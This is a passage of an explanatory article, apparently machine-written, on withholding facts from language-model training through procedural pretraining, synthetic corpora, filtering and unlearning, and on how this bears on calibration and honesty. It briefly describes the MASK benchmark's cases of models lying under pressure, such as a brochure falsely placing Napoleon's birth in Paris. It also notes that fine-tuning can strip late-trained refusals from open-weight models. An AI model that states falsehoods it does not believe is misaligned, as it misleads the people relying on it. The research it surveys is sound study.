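# Withholding facts from AI training data to force inference, and the effects on safety

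## What does it mean to withhold facts from a model in training?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Whatever it can state without help comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call the knowledge held in these weights parametric knowledge. Withholding facts from a model means training it so that some or most facts never enter its weights or do not stay there.

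Researchers withhold facts for different reasons. Some want a model that reasons well and looks things up when it needs them. Others want to keep particular knowledge, such as the biology behind weapons, out of models that anyone can download. Both groups assume that a network can lack facts and keep its other abilities. Both also have to consider what the model will do when a user asks for a fact it lacks. It may decline, look the fact up, guess, or work it out.

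### How facts get into the weights

Take the sentence "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, Corsica". Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After "Napoleon was born in", an untrained network spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The text continues with "Ajaccio", the prediction scores badly, and the training algorithm shifts the weights a little so that "Ajaccio" comes out more probable next time. Over a whole text the algorithm is raising the sum

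Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the weights. Nothing in this sum marks Ajaccio as a fact. The same small shifts teach grammar (after "born in" comes a place or a year), geography and biography all at once, which is why the three are hard to pull apart afterwards.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process under controlled conditions. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer, and trained a small network with 44 million parameters (weights) on them. Learning went through three phases. The network first learned general statistics, such as how often each birthplace occurs. Its score then plateaued at the best level possible from those statistics alone, without information about any individual.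 The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The network began to connect names with their attributes only after the plateau. The test biographies used wordings that the network had not seen for that person, so a good score meant that it had stored the fact and not merely a sentence.

During the standstill, the network builds the circuit it uses to recall facts. In the account that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier work, an early layer combines the pieces of Napoleon's name into one internal representation. The feed-forward layers that follow work like a lookup table and add stored attributes to that representation. A late layer then picks out the attribute that the sentence calls for, here the birthplace. To check whether the standstill reflects the building of this circuit, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network from scratch but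 gave it the attention patterns of a trained one. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens count, and with them already in place, the standstill disappeared.

Models recall facts better as they gain parameters, according to the literature surveyed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), so a model that must remember many facts has to be large. The storage is also brittle, because further training on sentences of the form "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A. A model that learned only sentences like "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio" may therefore fail to name the emperor who was born in Ajaccio.

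### Recalling, reading and inferring

To answer a closed-book question such as "Where was Napoleon born?", a model has to rely on its weights alone. An open-book question comes with a text that contains the answer, such as a page from a biography, so the model only has to find "Ajaccio" in it.

A model's memory of its training text is very different from its memory of its prompt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), compared the two for Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Its weights come to about 0.07 bits per token of its 15-trillion-token training text. While reading a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. The ratio is only suggestive, because it compares storage space rather than useful content. Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, broadly agreed with the comparison.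 He called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and compared the prompt to working memory. A model's answer to a question about a book is roughly right without the text, but much better when the prompt includes the relevant chapter.

A model infers an answer when it produces one that is not explicit in its weights or its prompt. For example, it can work out that Napoleon was born on an island by combining the facts that he was born in Ajaccio, that Ajaccio is in Corsica, and that Corsica is an island. These facts may come from the prompt, the weights, or both. Researchers call the inference out-of-context reasoning when the facts are scattered across the training data and none is in the prompt.

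The effect of withholding a fact depends largely on whether the fact follows from others. A model can't deduce from general principles that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769, so it has to be told. But a model that never read that he was born on Corsica could still work it out from the town, Ajaccio, and a map, which is called re-derivation. Zucchet and colleagues chose attributes that nobody can deduce from one another, so that their scores would measure only recall. Real knowledge includes both kinds of fact, in proportions that vary by subject.

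### Three motives and five ways

One motive for withholding facts is to get a smaller model that reasons better. If a large share of a model's parameters stores trivia, a model trained without it could be smaller and cheaper to run. It might also have to learn general methods for problems where it could otherwise recall the answer.

A second concern is that a model's stored facts can interfere with its use of the documents it is given. Suppose the prompt contains a novel in which Napoleon is born in Marseille, and the user asks where the novel's hero was born. The right answer is Marseille, but the model may favour Ajaccio because it learned Napoleon's real birthplace in training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to a mismatch between pretraining, which rewards recall, and users' expectation that the model will rely on the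 documents they supply. Stored facts also go out of date and are hard to inspect or correct individually.

The remaining motive is safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worry about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Developers cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them, so teaching a model to refuse late in training protects little if further training removes the refusals. Knowledge that was never in the weights should be harder to extract.

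These aims can conflict. A model built to make the best use of any text a user supplies will also make good use of a dangerous one, unless something else stops it.

Researchers withhold facts in five ways. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) starts a model on abstract sequences, generated by simple algorithms and containing no facts about the world, before it sees ordinary text. Cohen and colleagues replace each name their software detects with a numbered placeholder, so the model sees only that PERSON1 was born in a certain numbered place. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) moves facts to a database and excludes the looked-up values from the training loss, so the model learns to query the database for Napoleon's birthplace and gets little training pressure to memorize the answer. Data filtering removes a whole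 subject from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology that has dangerous uses, and *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) filtered out everything above the level of American elementary school for research purposes. Unlearning happens after training, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as a model that no longer shows the knowledge in a chosen set of examples but performs as before on unrelated tasks.

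None of the five approaches removes every fact from a model. In *Procedural Pretraining*, abstract data makes up as little as 0.1–0.3% of the training, and the model then trains on ordinary text full of facts. The aim is to build reasoning early, and no facts are withheld. Cohen and colleagues leave numbers and dates in place, so their PERSON1 still has a birthday in August 1769. Zhao and colleagues, from whom the Napoleon example comes, separate common knowledge from specific knowledge. The weights keep the common knowledge that Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some time and place, which is useful for understanding any biography. The date, the town and the mother's name go to the database. Filtering and unlearning separate a forget domain, the subject the model should not know, from a retain domain, which is everything else.

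### The cognitive core

Karpathy did much to popularise the hope that models trained on fewer facts would reason better. In a July 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he called current training wasteful because it requires models to memorise the internet. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because the large ones would help to rewrite the data into a cleaner form for their successors. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates the phrase "cognitive core" to his post of 27 June 2025, which described a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* traces the idea back at least a year further and notes that Sam Altman, the head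 of OpenAI, had called it a company goal.

Karpathy explained his reasons most fully in the October 2025 interview. He told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the network learn from its prompt and solve problems. He wanted to keep the circuits and remove much of the knowledge, because models rely on memorized knowledge and do poorly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. A model can repeat a random string of characters after one or two exposures, which no person can do. Karpathy considered people's poorer memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. He guessed that in perhaps twenty years, a core of about a billion parameters would be enough. When asked a factual question, such a model "knows that it doesn't know" and looks up the answer.

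Patel thought a billion parameters was far too many, given how fast models had been shrinking without losing ability. Karpathy held to the figure but conceded that the model should keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up cannot think in its head. So even the idea's leading advocate wants the model to know some facts, though not many. How many it needs is an open question, and Goedecke doubts that a model can reason without concrete facts to work on.

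All this is informed intuition, and Karpathy offered no experiment to support it. He predicted that the core can be small, that it will reason better because it has fewer memories, and that it will recognise the gaps in its own knowledge. Any one of these predictions could be true without the others.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, turned a similar intuition into a research programme. They suspect that next-token prediction lets a model exploit surface regularities. From a text full of sums such as 5+3=8 it may learn which symbol usually follows which, and never learn to add. They make three proposals:

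1. Train for reasoning by reinforcement learning from the start. In reinforcement learning a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so the model has to produce steps that lead to an answer and cannot simply copy the answer.
2. Begin with synthetic tasks that use a small set of symbols. Natural language has some 40,000 tokens, too many for trial and error from a blank start, so the model would first pick up habits of reasoning on easy material and carry them over to language.
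3. Separate the parts. A reasoning network would see only a short stretch of text at a time, and would learn to read from and write to an external memory that holds the knowledge.

They model the first proposal on the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, trained without human games and became stronger. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small 9×9 board and concluded that the head start from human games limited what reinforcement learning found later. However, Go has exact rules and an automatic verdict at the end of every game, while most questions people ask a language model have neither.

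To show that the problem exists, Han and colleagues tested six models on simple programming tasks in two languages that hardly anyone uses. One has eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells. In the other, Befunge, programs can run in any direction across a grid. The tasks would be trivial in a common language such as Python, and the prompt explained the full rules with worked examples. Average accuracy was about 12% in the tape language and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples to copy from, all six models printed two-letter words in Befunge at least 72% of the time, but none wrote a working factorial program. OpenAI's o1, the only model trained with extensive reinforcement learning, did far better than the others in the tape language. It scored 65% at printing words with ten examples, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, and 95% at copying an input, but only 1% at sorting five items.

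The scores come from 2024 models, so they are out of date. They also support the diagnosis less firmly than the proposal needs. Every model tested had extensive factual knowledge, so the test doesn't compare models with and without it. In the tape language, a copying program is very short and a sorting program is long, so length alone could explain a good part of the failures. o1 improved through reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining, without any knowledge being removed first. That result favours the first proposal's method but leaves open whether knowledge and reasoning need to be separated at all.

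### Calibration, accuracy and honesty

Karpathy's remark about a model that knows what it does not know amounts to a prediction about calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct.

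Suppose a model names the birthplaces of ten historical figures, gives 80% confidence for each answer, and gets six right. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A calibrated model would have got eight right or given 60% confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

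ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. Let the same model answer thirty more questions at 60% confidence and get 21 of them right. Accuracy in that bin is 0.70 and the gap 0.10, this time from too little confidence. The ECE is then (10/40) × 0.20 + (30/40) × 0.10 = 0.125. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

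The measure has known faults. The result changes with the choice of bins, and a model can bring it to zero cheaply. In the example 27 of 40 answers are right, so a flat 67.5% on every question would give a perfect ECE and no hint of which answers to doubt. Two other scores therefore usually accompany it:

- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better, and the first ten answers score 0.28 where a flat 60% would have scored 0.24.
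- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it, how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with 0.5 no better than a coin flip.

For the forty answers above, AUROC is 0.46 if ties count as half a win. The model was right less often when it was more confident.

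A model's confidence can mean the probability the network assigns to the words of its answer, a number the model gives when asked, or something a reader infers from its hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these measures do not always agree, so a claim of better calibration means little unless we know which one the researchers used. They also found that none of nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave any calibration score.

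A model can be uncertain because a question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. Withholding facts deliberately creates the second kind of uncertainty. Ideally, the model becomes less confident wherever facts are missing, and it abstains or looks them up. But this is not guaranteed. The networks that Zucchet and colleagues trained began to make confident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they learned facts about individuals who were in it.

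Accuracy, calibration and honesty can each fail while the other two hold. A model that gets three birthplaces in ten right, puts 30% confidence on each answer and always reports its best guess is inaccurate but calibrated and honest. One that gets nine in ten right and sincerely reports its best guesses is still miscalibrated if it puts only 50% confidence on each. A third model is accurate and calibrated but dishonest. Asked plainly where Napoleon was born, it answers "Ajaccio" with well-judged confidence, but it writes "Paris" when a user wants a brochure for a Paris museum that claims him as a local.

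Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* around cases like the brochure. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, and count it as lying when it says something different under pressure. A false statement that matches the belief counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a model can gain knowledge without becoming more honest about it.

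Ren and colleagues do not score a model as lying about something if it shows no consistent belief about it. By this definition, a model with no settled answer about Napoleon's birthplace cannot lie about it. Withholding facts from training could therefore raise a model's honesty score without making it more inclined to tell the truth.

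## Can a model learn to reason from data that contains few facts?

Researchers have tried to teach models to reason using abstract sequences of symbols, which contain no facts, and ordinary English in which the facts are invented or come from a small, chosen stock. Both kinds of data improve some reasoning skills, at least in small models. But nearly all of these models were also trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so the experiments rarely show what a model can do without facts.

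### The stack task and other abstract data

In procedural pretraining, a new model trains briefly on procedural data before it sees any language. One common example is the stack task. A stack is a memory that works like a pile of plates: a new item goes on top, and only the top item can come off. Each training sequence lists the items to put on the stack, with P meaning "take off the top item". After a dividing bar comes whatever is left, from top to bottom:

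1 2 3 P | 2 1

The program stacks 1, 2 and 3, and P takes off the 3, leaving the 2 on top of the 1. The model reads the part before the bar and predicts the part after it. Only those predictions count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The numbers are arbitrary symbols, and the program generates a new random sequence each time, so memorising sequences helps little and the model has to keep track of the stack through every step.

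*Procedural Pretraining* covers several such tasks. In some, the model copies, reverses or sorts a list, removes its duplicates, or merges it with another list. Others use balanced brackets such as ([{}]) or a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed local rule. After this stage, the model keeps its inner layers but gets a new vocabulary, because the symbol 2 in the stack task corresponds to no English word. It then goes through ordinary pretraining, during which all its weights can still change.

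The researchers first used tiny networks, most with two layers, to find out which skills the abstract data improves. One test measured recall from the prompt. The network was given 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair again, and had to produce its partner. Networks trained on this test from scratch averaged about 11% accuracy over ten runs, while networks first trained on balanced brackets reached 98%. Brackets may help because each closing bracket has to match one particular earlier bracket, so the network learns to look back for it.

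As a control, the researchers shuffled the procedural sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order. Accuracy fell back to 10%, so the benefit came from the structure of the data. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept their overall size but destroyed their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared, although some remained for sorting.

The same training made the tiny networks worse at some other tasks. Training on balanced brackets lowered their accuracy at sorting from 83% to 56%, and at adding numbers written backwards from 76% to 36%. The stack task lowered sorting accuracy to 21%. The cellular automaton raised accuracy at backwards addition to 91% but did not improve recall from the prompt. These results fit poorly with the idea that any abstract data would build one general reasoning ability. Each task seems to teach its own habits, which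 can help or hinder the next task.

The researchers measured how well larger networks predict ordinary text. Adding about two million tokens of procedural data, equal to 0.1–0.3% of the ordinary data, was enough to beat standard pretraining. With procedural data, a model could also reach the same loss as standard pretraining using 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, it needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code.

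A lower loss is only indirect evidence of better reasoning, because predicting web text also takes grammar and facts. Direct tests showed smaller gains. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on easy school science questions and from 27.6% to 28.3% on choosing a sensible ending for a short description. A small code model with abstract training solved a few simple programming problems, while the same model without it solved none in up to 80 attempts per problem.

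### Gains on chained questions

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning more directly in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters first on the stack task, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, and then on educational web text. Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) the models on about 20,000 questions with the relevant passages supplied.

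The questions take several steps to answer. For example, to name the island where Joséphine de Beauharnais's second husband was born, a model has to identify him as Napoleon and then find his birthplace. Shinnick and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller model's score rose from 38.1 to 42.0 on one set of these questions, MuSiQue. It also rose by 2.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The larger model improved on the first two sets and stayed about level on the third.

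Only chained questions, in which each step depends on the answer to the one before, benefited consistently. Questions that compare two separate facts, such as whether Napoleon was born before Wellington, showed no clear gain. This pattern fits the stack task, in which each operation acts on the result of the previous one. A further test trained small networks to follow arrows between ten points in a ring. A network trained on the stack task first learned to follow up to four arrows almost perfectly, while one with only language training still made mistakes at four.

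Abstract training improved the models' reasoning but not their text prediction. The smaller model predicted text about as well as one without abstract training, and the larger one did slightly worse. A researcher who chose abstract data only by its effect on loss could therefore miss the gain in reasoning.

The choice of task also matters in ways that nobody has fully explained. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which P removes the oldest item instead of the newest. The sequence above then becomes:

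1 2 3 P | 2 3

Models that began with the queue task instead of the stack task answered the multi-step questions worse than models with no abstract training, even though a queue also requires the model to keep track of a memory. A version of the stack task that listed the stack's final contents in random order retained much of the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues did not examine what the networks had learned internally, so there is no way yet to predict which abstract tasks will help.

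Timing also made a large difference. Shinnick and colleagues tried the stack task before, during and after language training. The gain was largest when the task came before any language, and that advantage lasted through billions of tokens of language. The gain was smaller when the task came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. When it came after all the language training, there was no gain. The MuSiQue score was then 37.9 with the best of three learning rates, slightly below the 38.1 of a model never trained on the stack task. With the highest rate, it dropped to 23.6.

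### Cellular automata and formal derivations

The position paper by Han and colleagues proposed training on a small set of symbols before language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), of which Han is a joint lead author, tested a similar approach. The experiment used a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every training sequence uses a new network and therefore a new rule. The model is given the grid at successive moments and has to predict what comes next. Stored facts can't help with this, so it must work out the rule from the earlier grids.

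Lee and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data and then on text, mathematics or code. The models learned up to 1.6 times faster, and in the main comparisons their perplexity improved by 4–6%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The automaton data also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model at the start of training learns mostly shallow patterns from text, while the automata force it to infer rules.

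The gains in reasoning were uneven. The share of grade-school maths problems that a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved within 32 tries rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four tries at each, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain entirely on synthetic data and add meaning later with a small, carefully chosen body of text, but every model in their experiments was still trained on billions of tokens of ordinary data.

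*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, "Q or P" follows from three premises, "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". The model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and has to write the next step. A program built the derivations from 247 rules and made copies with different letters so that the model could not rely on particular symbols.

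Cheng and colleagues then trained a model of 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, far more text for its size than in the other studies. They compared it with models that had started on brackets, on a mixture of sorting and list tasks, or directly on text. Final accuracy on 17 tasks, including word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of simple operations, was as follows:

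| First stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Formal derivations | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and list tasks | 76.8% |

The model that began with derivations also reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that began with text. Compression harmed it less, and after Cheng and colleagues removed about a third of its weights, it still matched the uncompressed model that began with text. This lends some support to Karpathy's hope that a model could reason well and be small, although the compressed model was trained on just as many facts as the others.

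Cheng and colleagues did each full training run only once, so small differences in their comparison mean little. They also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which may favour those models. They did not check whether the advantage persists after fine-tuning.

The earlier savings in data may not hold in longer training. *Procedural Pretraining* used sorting and list tasks when it matched the usual loss with about half the web text. In the longer training by Cheng and colleagues, tasks of the same kinds improved perplexity by less than 1% and left skills no better than with text alone. Even the derivations improved perplexity by only about 1%.

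One possible reason is that the head start fades as a model trains on more text. In its largest web-text experiment, *Procedural Pretraining* trained its model on about 5 tokens of text per parameter, and perplexity improved by about 5%. Lee and colleagues trained their largest model on about 33 tokens per parameter and saw a 6% improvement, which held steady throughout the run. Cheng and colleagues used about 400, and Llama 3 received more than 200. The studies differ in too many ways to show whether the head start fades, but experiments with little text per parameter may overstate what a commercial developer would gain.

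The studies also disagree about which layers of the network carry the benefit. If abstract data built reasoning separately from knowledge, the benefit might be expected in the attention layers, because the feed-forward layers are thought to store facts. Lee and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Resetting the attention weights after the automaton stage hurt performance most, and on web text, patterns carried over in the other layers interfered. *Procedural Pretraining* reports the opposite for web text, where keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best. Attention mattered most for pure code. The difference in abstract data may explain the disagreement, but the results so far do not show a reasoning part of the network that can be separated from a knowledge part.

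### Invented facts and selected facts

Some researchers keep ordinary language but change the facts in it. Cohen and colleagues hide names in real text. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) invent the facts instead, in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*. In one of their examples, the existence of a "Foo star" implies the existence of a "Bar star", and a Foo star exists. The reader can conclude that a Bar star exists without knowing what either star is.

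Morishita and colleagues argue that invented facts are essential for teaching logic. A model that sees a rule of deduction applied only to true statements about the Earth might learn that the rule holds only for statements about the Earth. It may also answer from memory without using the rule. Their program therefore fills its logical formulas with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. The exercises take one to eight steps each and together use about 50 rules of deduction.

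The corpus also includes premises that do not support a conclusion. Suppose a traveller with both a ticket and a passport can board, and the text mentions only the ticket. The model should then draw no conclusion about boarding. In early experiments, models trained only on valid deductions often drew unsupported conclusions. Morishita and colleagues therefore added up to 20 near misses of this kind to each exercise as distractors.

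They gave additional training on the corpus to existing models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest in any of the experiments described here. Scores rose by up to 30 points on tests of logic, up to 10 points on mathematics and code, and up to 6 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on a range of other tasks rose by at most 2 points. The gains on logic are much larger than those from abstract data.

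However, the models had already learned many facts, which Morishita and colleagues wanted them to keep. They found it critically important to use a training method that limits forgetting, probably because the models would otherwise forget real facts as they learned invented ones. Their results show that exercises without real facts can improve reasoning in a knowledgeable model, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could learn to reason from such exercises alone.

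*SYNTH* (2025) describes a corpus of the same name, made by the French AI company Pleias, that entirely replaces ordinary pretraining text. It starts from 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteer editors consider essential to an encyclopedia, with additions in specialised fields such as law and chemistry. Other language models wrote much of the corpus, as with the training text for Microsoft's phi models. They turned the articles into questions, worked solutions, conversations and writing tasks. For many of the solutions, the models were given the answer but wrote out the reasoning as if they did not yet have it.

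SYNTH leaves out most of the web, as well as code, which would have delayed the release, but it still includes facts. Pleias' *Baguettotron*, the page for the larger of two models trained on the corpus, lists memorising encyclopedic knowledge among the aims of the training. SYNTH therefore tests a more moderate idea, in which the model learns a limited set of facts and practises using them. This is close to the basic curriculum that Karpathy conceded a small model should have.

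Baguettotron has 321 million parameters, and its companion, Monad, has 56 million. Pleias trained both on no more than 200 billion tokens. It tested them on general exam questions, grade-school mathematics, multi-step questions about documents, and recall of the Wikipedia articles. Pleias reports that Baguettotron was the best model of its size and had used 10 to 50 times less data than models with similar or lower scores. Monad scored above chance on the same tests.

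We cannot determine from these comparisons how much the narrower choice of facts contributed, because the rival models also differ in design and in the form of their training text. Baguettotron, for example, has an unusually large number of layers. The models that generated SYNTH may also have passed on some of their abilities.

Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, used a model of 0.8 billion parameters to rewrite a collection of mathematical text, then trained new models of the same size on either the original or the rewritten version. Some of the rewrites spelled out the reasoning, and others made the text easier for a small model to learn from. Models trained on the rewrites matched the final score of those trained on the original with about three to six times fewer tokens on grade-school maths, and about 2.5 times fewer on harder problems. The model that rewrote the text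 was no larger than the models trained on it, so a more capable teacher cannot explain the gain. The result supports clearer explanations as a way to teach reasoning, but the rewrites kept the facts, so it leaves open whether removing them would help.

### When to introduce reasoning data

Shinnick and colleagues found that abstract data works best when a model is trained on it before any language. Two papers posted in November 2026 consider when to introduce reasoning data in ordinary language, such as worked maths solutions. Both favour introducing it early but recommend mixing it with other text.

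Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using a model with 150 million parameters. Worked solutions made up 20% of its training text in every run, and the rest was general mathematical text from the web. The loss on grade-school maths solutions was 1.744 when the worked solutions were present from the start. It rose steadily as they were introduced later, reaching 2.411 when they appeared only in the last fifth of training.

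Much of that rise may come from how densely the solutions were packed rather than from when they began. The total number of solutions stayed the same, so a later start concentrated them in the remaining training. In the most delayed run, the last fifth of training contained only solutions. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on worked solutions had a very high loss of 7.513. Delaying the solutions by just one fifth of the run raised the loss by only 0.01. The delay experiment gives no reason to hold back reasoning data, but starting at once seems only slightly better than starting a little later.

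In *Physics of Language Models* (December 2025), Allen-Zhu gives similar advice for a different reason. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1–2 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. Each prompt listed the birth years of three people and stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of these others without writing out any steps. Most did no better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter models of the standard design reached about 50%, but most of that advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the prompt stated the birth year directly, every model answered almost perfectly.

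Allen-Zhu recommends that developers include examples of reasoning early in pretraining and mix them with other data, because skills that are missing after pretraining are hard to add. None of the 64 runs varied the timing of reasoning data. The result does show that models learn even simple two-step reasoning very slowly from reading a vast number of facts, at least when they cannot write out their steps.

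The two papers don't conflict with the finding that abstract data must come first. Worked solutions share words and facts with the rest of the training text, but the stack task does not. Huang and colleagues never tried a first phase of reasoning data alone, and Shinnick and colleagues did not test worked solutions. All three papers agree that it is a mistake to wait until the end of training to add such data.

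### Plain facts as part of training

Huang and colleagues also asked how a model's training should be split between plain facts and reasoning that links them. They built a small artificial world in which, for example, Ann's teacher is Bob and Bob's neighbour is Carol. They trained the model on every fact individually but included only some of the facts in chains, such as "the neighbour of Ann's teacher is Carol". They then tested it on chains containing facts that had appeared only individually in training. Training on a mixture of facts and chains produced better results on this test than training on either alone.

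Longer chains called for more plain facts, which surprised the researchers. For a simplified network, they derived an approximate formula for the best weight β to give plain facts in training:

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q),

where L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that never appear in one. If half the facts appear in chains, the best weight is 0.50 for two steps and 0.61 for six. It never exceeds two thirds. A long chain uses up more of the training budget and still covers only some of the facts, so the model has to learn the others separately.

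The test was closed-book, so the formula applies to models that reason from memory. For those models, it suggests that practice in reasoning cannot replace facts. It is weaker evidence against training a cognitive core on few facts, because a cognitive core would reason over facts in its prompt, which is closer to what Shinnick and colleagues tested.

The experiments with real mathematical text are harder to interpret. The best mixture contained about 20% worked solutions, and training on solutions alone gave a very poor result. But there were only 277 million tokens of solutions, so the solutions-only model trained on the same ones about 36 times and probably memorised them. That repetition could explain the failure as well as a lack of facts could.

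### Model sizes and missing measurements

Most of the models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and most were trained on far more ordinary text than fact-poor data.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Data with few or selected facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Procedural Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 82 million tokens | Up to 10.5 billion tokens afterwards |
| Shinnick and colleagues | 360 million | About 1% of tokens | 7.2 billion tokens afterwards |
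| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 164 million tokens | Up to 98 billion tokens afterwards |
| Cheng and colleagues | 254 million | 2.5 billion tokens | About 100 billion tokens afterwards |
| Morishita and colleagues | 70 billion | Logic exercises | Over 15 trillion tokens beforehand |
| Pleias | 321 million | 200 billion tokens | None |

Only Pleias trained without ordinary pretraining text, and its corpus teaches facts on purpose, so nobody in these studies built and tested a model with few facts. The evidence therefore shows that a model can learn useful reasoning habits from data without facts, but not that a model with few facts reasons well.

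The studies report loss, perplexity and the share of correct answers, but none measured honesty, calibration or misuse. Perplexity combines the accuracy and calibration of next-token predictions in one number, and it does not measure whether a model's confidence in a whole answer is justified. The exercises with insufficient premises come closest to abstention, since they reward a model for drawing no conclusion. Morishita and colleagues did not test whether this behavior carries over to factual questions whose answers the model has not learned.

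## Does reasoning depend on the facts that would be removed?

Nearly all the models in the experiments above also learned plenty of facts, so those experiments don't show whether the reasoning needed the facts. Other researchers have studied ordinary models, either by tracing which training documents a model draws on for different kinds of question or by deleting weights that seemed to hold memories and checking what the model could still do. The results suggest that a model can lose many names and dates and still reason well about a text in its prompt. Arithmetic suffers much more, and reasoning from memory depends on how the training text uses its facts.

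### The case for separation

If facts and reasoning come from different training documents, a developer could in principle drop the documents that supply certain facts and keep those that teach reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined which documents influence which answers. Testing this directly would mean removing one document, retraining the model and comparing the answers, which would take far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. They instead used influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how much more or less probable an answer would become if one document counted slightly more in training.

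The researchers scored 5 million documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 questions about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required simple maths, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

For 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents. For the maths questions the figures were 7% and zero, even though the answers to many of the intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for maths mostly showed how to do something. For example, code or formulas for calculating a slope ranked among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with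 one slope question also tended to help with the others, while most factual questions depended on their own documents.

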